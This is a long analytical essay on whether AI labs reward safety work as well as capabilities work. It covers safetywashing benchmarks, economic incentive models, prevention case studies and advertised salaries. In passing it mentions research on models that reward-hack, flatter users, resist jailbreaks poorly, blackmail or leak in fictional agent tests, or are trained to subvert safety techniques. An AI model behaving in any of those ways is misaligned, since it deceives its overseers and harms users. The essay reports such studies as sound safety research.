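# Prestige, Promotion and Career Rewards for Safety and Capabilities Work at AI Labs

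## What counts as safety work, capabilities work and a career reward

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their technical staff do capabilities work, which aims to make models able to do more, and others do safety work, which aims to prevent harm from the models. Both groups come from much the same pool of machine-learning researchers and engineers, so a lab that pays, promotes or admires one group more gives ambitious people a reason to join that group. No lab appears to publish its promotions, or its pay by type of role, so any comparison of the two groups has to rely on indirect evidence.

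### The jobs

Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend, and how to make it do so. One project listed in Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train a language model to subvert the company's safety techniques and see how well it succeeds. Interpretability researchers try to understand how a model works internally. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes the goal as converting a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into concepts people can understand. A typical task is to find the internal activity associated with a concept, then switch it off and see what changes.

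Dangerous-capability testers check whether a new model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network. They might test it on biosecurity and hacking before the company decides whether to release it. Safeguards engineers build defences around models that customers already use. The duties in Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* include building classifiers, which are programs that flag misuse automatically, and monitoring for cyberattacks that stretch over several exchanges.

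Capabilities work includes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The engineer in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* role shortens the time each training step takes and answers alarms during a launch, sometimes at weekends. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well, so a researcher may spend months building the grader that scores the attempts. Infrastructure engineers build what the other teams need. For example, Anthropic has advertised for someone to build a web crawler that gathers training data from across the internet. Product engineers turn the model into something people will use, for instance by cutting the wait before a coding assistant starts to answer.

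The skills overlap a good deal. Anthropic's *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards* calls for large-scale distributed systems, which is also what a pretraining team needs.

### Where the border blurs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the clearest example of work that counts as both safety and capabilities work. People rank several answers from a model. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. As Delaney and colleagues note, researchers first developed the method as a safety technique. It offered a way to teach a model what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a rule.

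OpenAI then used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. Ouyang and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* reports that human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The new models were also more truthful and less toxic, and their scores on academic language tests hardly changed. RLHF apparently made what the model already knew usable rather than teaching it much, which is very valuable to a company selling a product.

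ChatGPT then started an argument about whether alignment researchers had unintentionally done capabilities work. A commenter under the forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* claimed that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The same commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Another participant thought the team behind ChatGPT would have built RLHF, or something as good, without the people who pioneered it. Both views are guesses that can't be tested. The second participant seems right that such a useful method would soon have been discovered anyway, but that affects only how much the alignment researchers sped up progress, not whether RLHF counts as safety work.

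Current job descriptions have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* designs better reward models for production training and also looks for reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The company wants the results to improve both capabilities and safety. Its Model Evaluations team measures both on a single platform. Delaney and colleagues state that there is no clear boundary between the two.

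A workable rule is to sort each job by its main aim. A researcher who trains a saboteur model then does safety work and an engineer who speeds up pretraining does capabilities work, but a reward-model scientist could count as either. That choice affects any comparison of rewards. Suppose labs value safety staff mainly when their work also improves the product. Safety would then look well rewarded if reward-model scientists counted as safety staff and neglected if they didn't, even though everyone's pay and rank would be the same.

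### Safetywashing

The same ambiguity affects the scores that outsiders, and perhaps managers, use to judge whether a model has become safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used that name for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They asked how many safety benchmarks (standard tests of some safety property) would show higher scores if a developer simply trained a bigger model.

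Their method is simple. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a set of ordinary capability tests, put every test on the same scale, and extracted the first principal component, the single direction along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. A model's position along it is its capabilities score. They then computed the rank correlation, across models, between that score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. A selection of their results:

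| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
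| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Tests of knowledge tended to show this correlation and several tests of behavior did not, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

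Their calibration example shows how a respectable metric can mislead. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, equals E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)], where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, yet the first scores 0.24 and the second about 0.05. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy, while the square root of the calibration term had a 20.1% correlation.

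A high correlation suggests that a property will improve with scale anyway, so a rise in the score is weak evidence that anyone did safety work. The property can still be important. A low correlation doesn't show whether the benchmark is any good. The WMDP correlation is negative almost by construction, because models get lower scores for knowing more.

Later studies mostly support the finding but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with rankings on capability tests than with one another. Refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) were exceptions. One widely used bias measure, BBQ accuracy, correlated more closely with reasoning than with other bias tests, and Desai and colleagues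 found that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study of 134 models, found that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities, which makes any single "safety score" doubtful.

In tests of model behaviour, greater capability seems to add little safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm score, where higher is safer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a composite of two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary agent tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation shrank to −0.16 with 40 models instead of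 21, so its sign is unreliable. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety between developers. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory and can't say what the developers did differently, but the pattern is what one would expect if safety takes separate effort.

Ren and colleagues suggest three sources of safetywashing. Companies want to look responsible, and researchers want grants. The third, "safety by association", bears most directly on careers: people tend to count work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work by default, even when they would consider the same paper ordinary capabilities work if others had written it. Ren and colleagues offer this as an explanation and did not count cases. If they are right, anyone who measures rewards by team name will count some capabilities work as safety work.

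### Four rewards that can come apart

A career reward is anything in a job that helps a person advance, such as pay, rank, credit or esteem. Pay is salary, bonus and equity (a share in the company). Rank is a person's level on the promotion ladder for their type of job, along with any authority that level carries. Credit is being named as a contributor to a result, such as a paper or a model. Esteem is what colleagues and the wider field think of the work and the people who do it.

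High pay need not bring authority. For its safeguards engineers Anthropic advertised a salary of $350,000 to $500,000. The company describes the work as feeding into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on managing risk as models grow stronger, but the listed duties include no power to delay or refuse a release. An engineer could earn half a million dollars a year, find a serious flaw, and still have to persuade somebody else to act on it. (Job advertisements rarely spell out who decides what, so the omission doesn't prove that the engineer has no say. The salary doesn't prove the opposite either.)

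An alignment researcher may end up with a public record of their work, while a pretraining engineer may end up with the respect of the colleagues who know what they did. Anthropic lists contributing to papers, blog posts and talks among an alignment researcher's projects. For a pretraining engineer in London, it lists internal documentation instead, and warns that the knowledge gained does not transfer easily. In return it offers something closer to esteem, the chance to train "the models that will define the future of AI".

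Esteem also depends on who is judging. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which serves readers who choose jobs by the good they might do, lists a safety post at Anthropic titled *Machine Learning Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards Research*. The board gives the salary and separately marks the post as a route to direct impact and to career capital, meaning skills and standing that help later on. That is one community's judgement, and colleagues at Anthropic may not share it.

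### What the evidence can bear

Company documents include blog posts, policies and system cards, which are the reports on safety tests that developers publish with their models. They are good evidence of what a lab has publicly committed to, but they overrepresent favourable information. In its job advert *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, Safeguards Research*, Anthropic tells applicants that it could not have deployed models like Claude Opus 4 without the safety systems the team builds. That may well be true, but the advert is meant to attract applicants, and it doesn't show how the team fares at promotion time. Counts of published papers can also mislead because, as Delaney and colleagues caution, labs may withhold safety research that would help competitors or attackers.

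Job advertisements are useful evidence because they commit a company to a pay range and a list of duties. But they don't show who was hired or how that person advanced, and one company's advertisements can't represent an industry. The pay ranges usually leave out equity, which may be the larger part of total compensation. Advertisements also include standard text that can contradict the terms of the specific job. The London pretraining advertisement requires five days a week in the office and, further down, at least 25% of the time.

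Contributor lists publish people's names, so they can be used to count contributors. But the company chooses the headings, so someone who spent a year on refusals within a general training team may be listed under training. The lists also don't show how much each person did or what others thought of their work.

Surveys can in principle reach both contented and discontented staff, but the results depend on who replies, and people at secretive companies have reasons not to. Respondents also report what they believe they value, which may not match how they choose between two job offers.

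Testimony from people who have left a lab overrepresents the dissatisfied, so it is slanted in the opposite direction from company documents. People who leave on good terms seldom write open letters, and those who stay have colleagues and unsold equity as reasons not to criticize the lab publicly. Yet leavers are often the only outside source on a particular decision. Their accounts can be good evidence that something happened, but not of how often it happens. Statements from either side deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest, as when a departing critic praises the lab's treatment of its safety staff or a company admits that it passed them over.

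## Why prevented harm is hard to reward

A lab's leaders could value safety as much as capabilities and still reward it less. Employers can only reward what they observe, and when a safeguard works, there is often nothing to observe. Economists worked out the consequences of this in the 1990s, with teachers, salespeople and factory workers in mind. Mathematics and case studies from other industries support their theory. No one seems to have tested it on bonuses or promotions at an AI lab, so its implications for labs are still predictions.

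### The multitask problem

A school that pays teachers based on their students' test scores may get better scores but worse teaching, because teachers neglect whatever the test leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows more generally that when one of two tasks is easier to measure, rewarding it draws effort away from the other.

In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only a noisy measure of what it produced, and pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each measured result. The bonus can also stand for a promotion, provided that the promotion depends on measured results. The model needs six quantities:

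- e, the employee's effort on each task
- B, the value to the employer of one unit of effort on each task
- β, the bonus rate for each task
- C, a matrix that sets the personal cost of effort at ½e′Ce (a positive number off the diagonal means that work on one task makes the other more tiring)
- Σ, the variance of the noise in each measure
- r, the strength of the employee's dislike of risk

The employee adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals the bonus it earns, so β = Ce, or e = C⁻¹β. If the tasks compete for effort, a higher bonus for one raises effort on that task and lowers effort on the other.

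Noise makes a bonus partly a lottery. An employee who dislikes risk will accept it only for extra pay of ½rβ′Σβ, so a large bonus on a noisy measure is expensive. The best bonus rates maximize what employer and employee gain together, which is the value of the work minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk:

B′e − ½e′Ce − ½rβ′Σβ

The salary doesn't appear because it only moves money from one side to the other. Replacing e with C⁻¹β and setting the derivative to zero gives C⁻¹B − C⁻¹β − rΣβ = 0. Multiplying by C and rearranging then gives the bonus rates, where I is the identity matrix:

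β = (I + rCΣ)⁻¹B

Suppose a researcher does both capabilities and safety work, and the company values a unit of either at 1. Let r be 1, and let C have diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.3, so that the two tasks compete moderately for the researcher's energy. The noise variance for capabilities is 0.25 throughout.

| Noise variance for safety | Capabilities bonus | Safety bonus | Capabilities effort | Safety effort |
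|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The researcher splits effort evenly when both measures are equally good. If the safety measure is much noisier, the safety bonus falls by three quarters and safety effort almost disappears, even though the company still values the two tasks equally. The remaining bonus of 0.19 produces little safety effort because nearly all of it is needed to offset the capabilities bonus, which draws effort away from safety.

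Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that the formula applies only if the best plan puts some effort into every task, and this affects the last row. If safety effort can't fall below zero, the company does better by dropping the safety bonus and paying 0.8 for capabilities. The joint gain is then 0.40 instead of 0.31, and the researcher does no safety work. With these numbers, dropping the bonus becomes the better choice once the noise variance for safety exceeds about 1.5. The formula's answer still holds if effort can be negative, as when an engineer removes checks to finish sooner. In both cases, the company gets almost no safety work from this researcher.

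The model determines bonus rates but not total pay, so a safety researcher could have a small bonus and a very large salary. The theory predicts that doing safety work well makes less difference to a person's rewards than doing capabilities work well.

### Weak bonuses or separate jobs

If the neglected task is important enough, the employer may do best to pay no bonus. In an example from Holmstrom and Milgrom, a homeowner hires a builder and can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. The job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder finds both kinds of effort equally tiring. Any bonus for punctuality will then draw all of the builder's effort to punctuality. With a flat fee, the builder has no reason to prefer either and can follow the homeowner's wishes. The flat fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind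 risk.

By the same reasoning, a lab that considered safety essential and expected the same researchers to do both safety and capabilities work would pay them mainly in salary and keep the bonus for capabilities small. This works only if people will do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they will, because people enjoy work up to a point.

Fast-food chains fit the pattern. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a franchisee bears the loss if the restaurant deteriorates, whereas an employed manager with a large sales bonus could let that happen. They also cite research finding that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to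 measure. Both facts were known before the model, so they support it less than a successful prediction would.

The other option is to separate the jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two identical employees and many small tasks, the company should never make both employees responsible for the same task, because it would then have to compensate both for the risk from the same noisy measurement. It should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one employee and the easiest to the other, who gets stronger incentives and works harder.

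In the worked example with a safety variance of 4, a capabilities specialist would get a bonus rate of 0.8 and a safety specialist 0.2, and their efforts would equal those rates. The safety specialist would do far more safety work than two generalists on the formula's bonus rates, who would together supply about 0.01. But the gap in bonuses would be wider than before. The company would also gain more from a second capabilities specialist than from a safety specialist, unless it valued a unit of safety effort at least twice as highly as a unit of capabilities effort. Leaders who value the two equally might therefore hire no safety specialist.

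Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely a company can divide up work. A factory can't always make one worker responsible for speed and another for care. The same must be true of pretraining, where the engineer who launches a training run is also best placed to notice problems with it. A separate safety team doesn't remove that engineer's incentive to continue the run.

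Labs may also find weak bonuses hard to sustain. Bénabou and Tirole (2013), in *Bonus Culture*, model companies that compete for talented workers and can't tell in advance who is talented. Competition leads the companies to rely more and more on performance pay, which draws effort away from tasks that are hard to write into a contract, such as risk management. The resulting loss can be larger than when a single dominant employer keeps bonuses too low. A lab that set weak bonuses to protect safety work might lose its best capabilities researchers to a rival that didn't.

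### How long a safeguard takes to prove itself

The noise variance of 4 in the worked example may be too low for safety work. Suppose a team tries to reduce the yearly risk of a serious incident from 10% to 5%. Success would be an excellent result, but the chance of a year without an incident is 95% if the team succeeds and 90% if it fails. A manager who initially thought success and failure equally likely should be about 51% confident of success after one year without an incident, and 57% confident after five in a row.

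A proper statistical test needs much more data. Suppose the company will accept a 5% chance of crediting a team that achieved nothing, and wants an 80% chance of recognizing a team that halved the risk. The usual normal approximation gives the number of team-years that it has to observe:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 180

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve points for the 5% and the 80%. Over 180 team-years, the company would expect about 18 incidents if the team achieved nothing and 9 if it succeeded. A lab with ten such teams would need 18 years to collect that much data, even if it already knew that the original risk was 10%. If it had to estimate that risk from teams without the safeguard, it would need about 340 team-years from each group.

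In the multitask model, these figures give a year's incident record a noise variance of roughly 19 to 36, if one unit of effort is the work that halves the risk. But an engineer who shortens a training step can time the step before and after the change. Few people stay in one job long enough to be promoted on their incident record, so managers have to judge most safety staff on something else.

### Credit for fixing what has already broken

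Prevention can go unrewarded even where failures are common. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, took their title from the words of an engineer at a car company. Over a decade they carried out more than a dozen case studies of companies that were trying to improve the way they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil. They explain what they saw with four feedback loops, all of which start when output falls below its target:

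- **Work Harder.** Managers press people to spend more time working. Output rises immediately, but only for as long as the extra work continues.
- **Work Smarter.** People spend time on training, maintenance and the causes of defects. Output rises only after a delay, but the gain lasts.
- **Shortcuts.** People under pressure skip maintenance and training to free up time. Output rises, and the damage appears later.
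- **Reinvestment.** A process that is getting better leaves more time for improvement, and one that is getting worse leaves less, so either trend reinforces itself.

When Shortcuts is followed by Reinvestment in its downward direction, the company falls into what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap, in which it works harder and harder to maintain the same output. Capability here means how well a process runs, not what an AI model can do.

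Managers in the trap wrongly conclude that their staff are the problem. Suppose they want six more hours of productive work per person each week and increase the pressure. Staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training. The managers attribute all six hours to greater effort, so they conclude that people had been slacking and overestimate the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. When the neglected process later deteriorates, they blame the staff again.

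The trap then affects promotions, because a company that depends on last-minute rescues promotes the rescuers. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he owed his rise to having "delivered programs under duress". Over time such people fill the senior posts and favor others like themselves. In the multitask model, the bonus gap depends only on how noisy the measures are, but here the people who set the rewards come to believe in them, so the gap could persist even after measurement improved.

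In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, modeled the problem and traced it to cuts in planned maintenance. The cuts had led to more breakdowns, which took up the time of the mechanics who could have prevented the next ones. The team turned its model into a game in which players who invest in maintenance see costs rise before they fall. About 1,200 people had attended workshops on the game by the end of 1992. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted the program, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't.

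One member of the team predicted that success would undermine the program, because managers would move people elsewhere as soon as the problems declined. Company-wide cost-cutting then took staff away and limited the program's growth. Safety staff could face the same problem, since they may appear less necessary the better they do their job.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen this happen in the game and persisted. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team stopped a waste of butane that had cost $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and $5,000, and members of the team had known how to do it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman say the team members hadn't acted sooner because they believed they had no time or resources and couldn't make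 a difference. The lack of any reward may also have played a part, but the case doesn't establish that.

These are case studies, and neither company assigned the program at random. The Lima staff, for instance, were also trying to save a refinery that BP had said it would close. The cases are still good evidence that experienced managers can underinvest in prevention for years, even when doing so costs them money.

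A refinery with hundreds of pump failures a year can see within months whether prevention is working. A lab can probably do the same for frequent, minor misuse of its models, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. So for the gravest risks, a lab can't use the Lima remedy of letting results win people over.

### Impressing the next employer

Ambitious people also work for the sake of jobs they don't have yet. Holmstrom's career-concerns model, in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), explains how this motivates them without any bonus. In the model, nobody knows exactly how able a worker is, including the worker. Each result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Future employers see the result and offer pay according to the ability they infer, so the worker puts in extra effort to look more able. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, but the worker still has to make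 it, because without it the result would be worse and employers would infer lower ability.

If ability and luck both follow normal distributions, employers give a single result a weight of v/(v + s), where v is the variance of ability among workers and s is the variance of luck. With v at 1, the luck variances from the worked example give weights of 0.8 for a capabilities result and 0.2 for a safety result. The same apparent success would therefore raise a capabilities researcher's reputation four times as much as a safety researcher's. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmstrom's mathematics, but the results remain qualitatively the same.

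*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) emphasizes that these career incentives depend on what outsiders can see. That may favor alignment researchers who publish over pretraining engineers, since a rival lab can tell that a model is good without knowing who made it good. Career concerns probably do the most harm to someone like a safeguards engineer, whose best work may be a system that blocks an attack. That success is hard to measure, and nobody outside the company hears about it.

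Holmstrom concludes that career motives can help or harm a company, depending on how closely the worker's gains in reputation match the company's gains. So a safety researcher may have good reason to write an original paper even when a dull monitoring system would prevent more harm.

Mixed jobs may also weaken incentives. *The economics of career concerns, part II* applies a similar model to government agencies and finds that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders are unsure which missions it is really pursuing. Much the same could apply to the reward-model scientist whose work serves both safety and capabilities, because an outsider can't easily tell which of the two a success demonstrates. In the model, specialization also strengthens officials' incentives, which is another argument for separate safety jobs.

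### Safety work that can be measured

A lot of safety work produces numbers, such as a jailbreak rate (the share of attacks that get a model to do something it should refuse) or a monitor's recall (the share of harmful actions it catches). These measures needn't be noisy, because a team can run many test attacks without waiting for a real one.

The theory predicts little or no gap for such work, as in the top row of the table. This makes the theory easier to test. If labs reward well-measured safety work about as generously as capabilities work and neglect the rest, measurement is a plausible cause. If they neglect the well-measured work too, there must be another explanation, perhaps that leaders value safety less.

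But a precise measure can still leave out most of what matters. A model that refuses every request has a jailbreak rate of zero but is useless. A team can calculate recall only for harmful actions that somebody planted or later discovered, so high recall is little evidence about kinds of harm that nobody has thought of. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employees' ability to manipulate a measure can affect the best bonus rates in exactly the same way as noise. Ren and colleagues found that scores on some safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so a bonus tied to one of those benchmarks would partly reward capabilities work.

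Measuring one part of safety well can even reduce the effort that goes to the rest. Suppose the researcher in the worked example has a third task, the unmeasured part of safety, which has equal value and competes with the other two in the same way. Capabilities and the measured part of safety each have a noise variance of 0.25, and the unmeasured part has 4. If effort can't be negative, the best plan is to pay a bonus of 0.75 for each of the two measured tasks and nothing for the third, which then gets no effort. Researchers would win promotions for lowering jailbreak rates, and nobody would look for the failures that the tests miss.

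### People who would do the work anyway

Some safety staff presumably chose the work because they believe it is important, and would do it without a bonus. If the researcher in the model gets personal satisfaction worth 0.5 from each unit of safety effort, and the noise variance for safety is 4, safety effort rises from 0.01 to 0.56 and capabilities effort falls from 0.62 to 0.45.

The bonus rates, however, stay at 0.62 and 0.19, because the formula depends on how quickly effort becomes more tiring, and a constant satisfaction per unit doesn't change that. Motivation therefore removes the shortage of safety work in this example but not the reward gap. It may also reduce total pay, since people who enjoy their work will accept a lower salary.

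A capabilities bonus still draws motivated staff away from safety work. This researcher's safety effort would be 0.55 with no bonuses and 0.29 with a bonus of 0.8 for capabilities alone. A lab that relies on its researchers' sense of mission therefore has a reason to keep capabilities bonuses modest for anyone who does both kinds of work. The mission gives talented researchers no extra reason to choose safety if they have no strong views about it and mainly want to advance.

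## Pay and equity for safety and capabilities staff

OpenAI's advertised salaries for safety and capabilities jobs are fairly close. Anthropic's were also close in January 2026, but by late April its salary range for reinforcement learning jobs started at the top of its range for alignment jobs. Pay also includes equity, but neither company appears to publish how much each team receives.

### Advertised salaries

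A useful comparison needs jobs that call for similar skills. At Anthropic, alignment researchers run machine-learning experiments, and so does the engineer in the *Research Engineer, Machine Learning (Reinforcement Learning)* role, who builds the tasks that teach models to use computers and write software. The *Research Engineer, Pretraining* role involves research on the design of new models. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) is a later posting of the alignment job.

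OpenAI's teams allow closer matches between safety and capabilities jobs. The *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* trains AI agents to avoid harmful actions. OpenAI also has a Personal AGI team that works on post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves. The *Researcher, Alignment* tests and trains models to follow human intent, while the *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* makes models more capable before they go into ChatGPT. A safety post in pretraining pairs with the architecture work in *Researcher, Training*. The *Researcher, Alignment Science* and the *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* both mainly use reinforcement learning, the first to make models honest and the second to improve their reasoning.

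The pairings are approximate. Each date is one on which the advertisement was online.

| Safety job | Advertised salary | Capabilities job | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment (Jan 2026) | $315,000–340,000 | Anthropic, reinforcement learning (Jan 2026) | $280,000–425,000 |
| Anthropic, alignment (Mar 2026) | $350,000–500,000 | Anthropic, reinforcement learning (Apr 2026) | $500,000–850,000 |
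| Anthropic, alignment (Jun 2026) | $350,000–500,000 | Anthropic, pretraining (Jun 2026) | $350,000–850,000 |
| OpenAI, agent safety (Sep 2026) | $380,000–500,000 | OpenAI, Personal AGI (Aug 2026) | $380,000–500,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment (undated) | $295,000–500,000 | OpenAI, post-training (Jun 2026) | $295,000–555,000 |
| OpenAI, pretraining safety (Jun 2026) | $295,000–445,000 | OpenAI, training (undated) | $300,000–600,000 |
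| OpenAI, alignment science (Jun 2026) | $250,000–445,000 | OpenAI, reasoning (undated) | $295,000–445,000 |

Two more safety jobs at OpenAI, *Researcher, Interpretability* and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, had the same range as the reasoning job. The midpoints of OpenAI's six safety ranges average about $383,000, and those of its four capabilities ranges average about $421,000, which is 10% more. This comparison is rough because it uses only ten advertisements, and a typical recruit may not earn the midpoint. The widest gap, in pretraining, is the least certain. OpenAI's Training advertisement is undated, and at least its text is old, since it lists o1-mini, a model from 2024, among the team's recent work.

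The agent safety job has the highest starting salary of the six, although OpenAI requires no background in safety for it. The frontier risk mitigations job starts $85,000 lower, even though OpenAI looks for at least two years of experience in AI safety and four in research engineering. OpenAI may be paying for skill at training frontier models, which its capabilities teams also want, rather than for knowledge of safety. If so, a capabilities researcher could move to agent safety without a pay cut, but a safety specialist without that skill might earn less.

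The change at Anthropic was much larger. Between January and April 2026, the gap between the midpoints of the alignment and reinforcement learning pay ranges grew from $25,000 to $250,000. Anthropic raised both ranges but doubled the top of the reinforcement learning range. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025) still listed the higher range in August.

Seniority could explain some of this. Anthropic ties the experience it requires to internal job levels, and a pay range as wide as $350,000 may cover several of them. But judging by the stated requirements, the reinforcement learning recruits don't seem much more senior. For RL Engineering, Anthropic suggests four or more years of software engineering, and for alignment, "significant" engineering experience, some research experience and some familiarity with safety. Rival companies may be offering more for reinforcement learning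 engineers, or alignment researchers may accept less because they care about the work, but the advertisements don't show how much each of these factors matters.

Advertised salary ranges also change for reasons that may have little to do with what people earn. In April 2024 Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* advertisement listed a range of $280,000 to $600,000. By January 2026 the top had fallen to $340,000, a drop of more than 40%. Anthropic more likely narrowed the advertisement to fewer levels than cut its alignment researchers' pay that sharply while competitors were trying to hire them. The 2026 gap in advertised pay between capabilities and safety jobs is harder to explain by wording alone, because three capabilities advertisements had a maximum of $850,000 while alignment and safeguards jobs both stopped at $500,000.

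None of these figures includes equity. OpenAI also offers performance bonuses to eligible employees, and Anthropic's January advertisements mentioned possible incentive pay. Two people on the same salary at OpenAI could therefore receive very different total pay. If managers can measure capabilities results more easily than safety results, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that this difference will tend to favor the best capabilities researchers. Safety researchers are still well paid by OpenAI's standards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI salaries typically begin above $200,000 for many roles, and every safety range in the table starts higher than that. Google DeepMind, which belongs to a large public company with its own pay system, may pay differently from both companies.

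### OpenAI's retention awards

In August 2025, the day before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI announced special awards for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its workforce. Business Standard, citing The Information, reported that the awards went to technical research and engineering staff. The amounts ranged from the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, depending on performance, seniority and role, and recipients could choose cash or equity. The awards vest in quarterly instalments over two years. If the instalments are equal, someone with a $2 million award who leaves after a year would normally lose $1 million.

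Researchers and engineers in OpenAI units including applied engineering, scaling and safety were eligible for one-time retention payouts, according to Gülen (2025), *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*. NDTV, citing The Verge, lists the same three units. The evidence is press reporting of a message that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to staff, not a published policy.

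OpenAI could have made its safety teams eligible and still paid them less on average than their colleagues, because role and performance both affected the amount. NDTV reported that top researchers would receive mid-single-digit millions and engineers hundreds of thousands, but it gave no breakdown by team. An alignment researcher might have been in either group.

The inclusion of safety researchers in the awards still suggests that OpenAI thought they could find jobs elsewhere and would be hard to replace. Altman attributed the awards to "movement in the market" for AI talent, and OpenAI could have saved a lot of money by leaving safety researchers out.

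### Meta's offers

Much of that movement came from Meta. By the end of June 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had recruited four senior OpenAI researchers for a new superintelligence lab, according to Techzine's *OpenAI eases pressure on staff as Meta headhunts key personnel*. Altman said on a podcast that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He had a reason to make a competitor look reckless, but sources inside OpenAI told reporters the figure was accurate in some cases. A source at Meta said the company hadn't formally extended its salary scales but in practice no longer capped pay for exceptional people.

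In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) puts pay packages for the most elite researchers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An alignment researcher on a $500,000 salary, the top of Anthropic's range, would need 200 years to earn $100 million.

Neither Techzine nor Curi identifies the people who received the largest offers or describes their research. Meta was recruiting for a lab devoted to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), so it was probably paying mainly for capabilities expertise. But a well-known alignment researcher with experience training large models might also have received an enormous offer.

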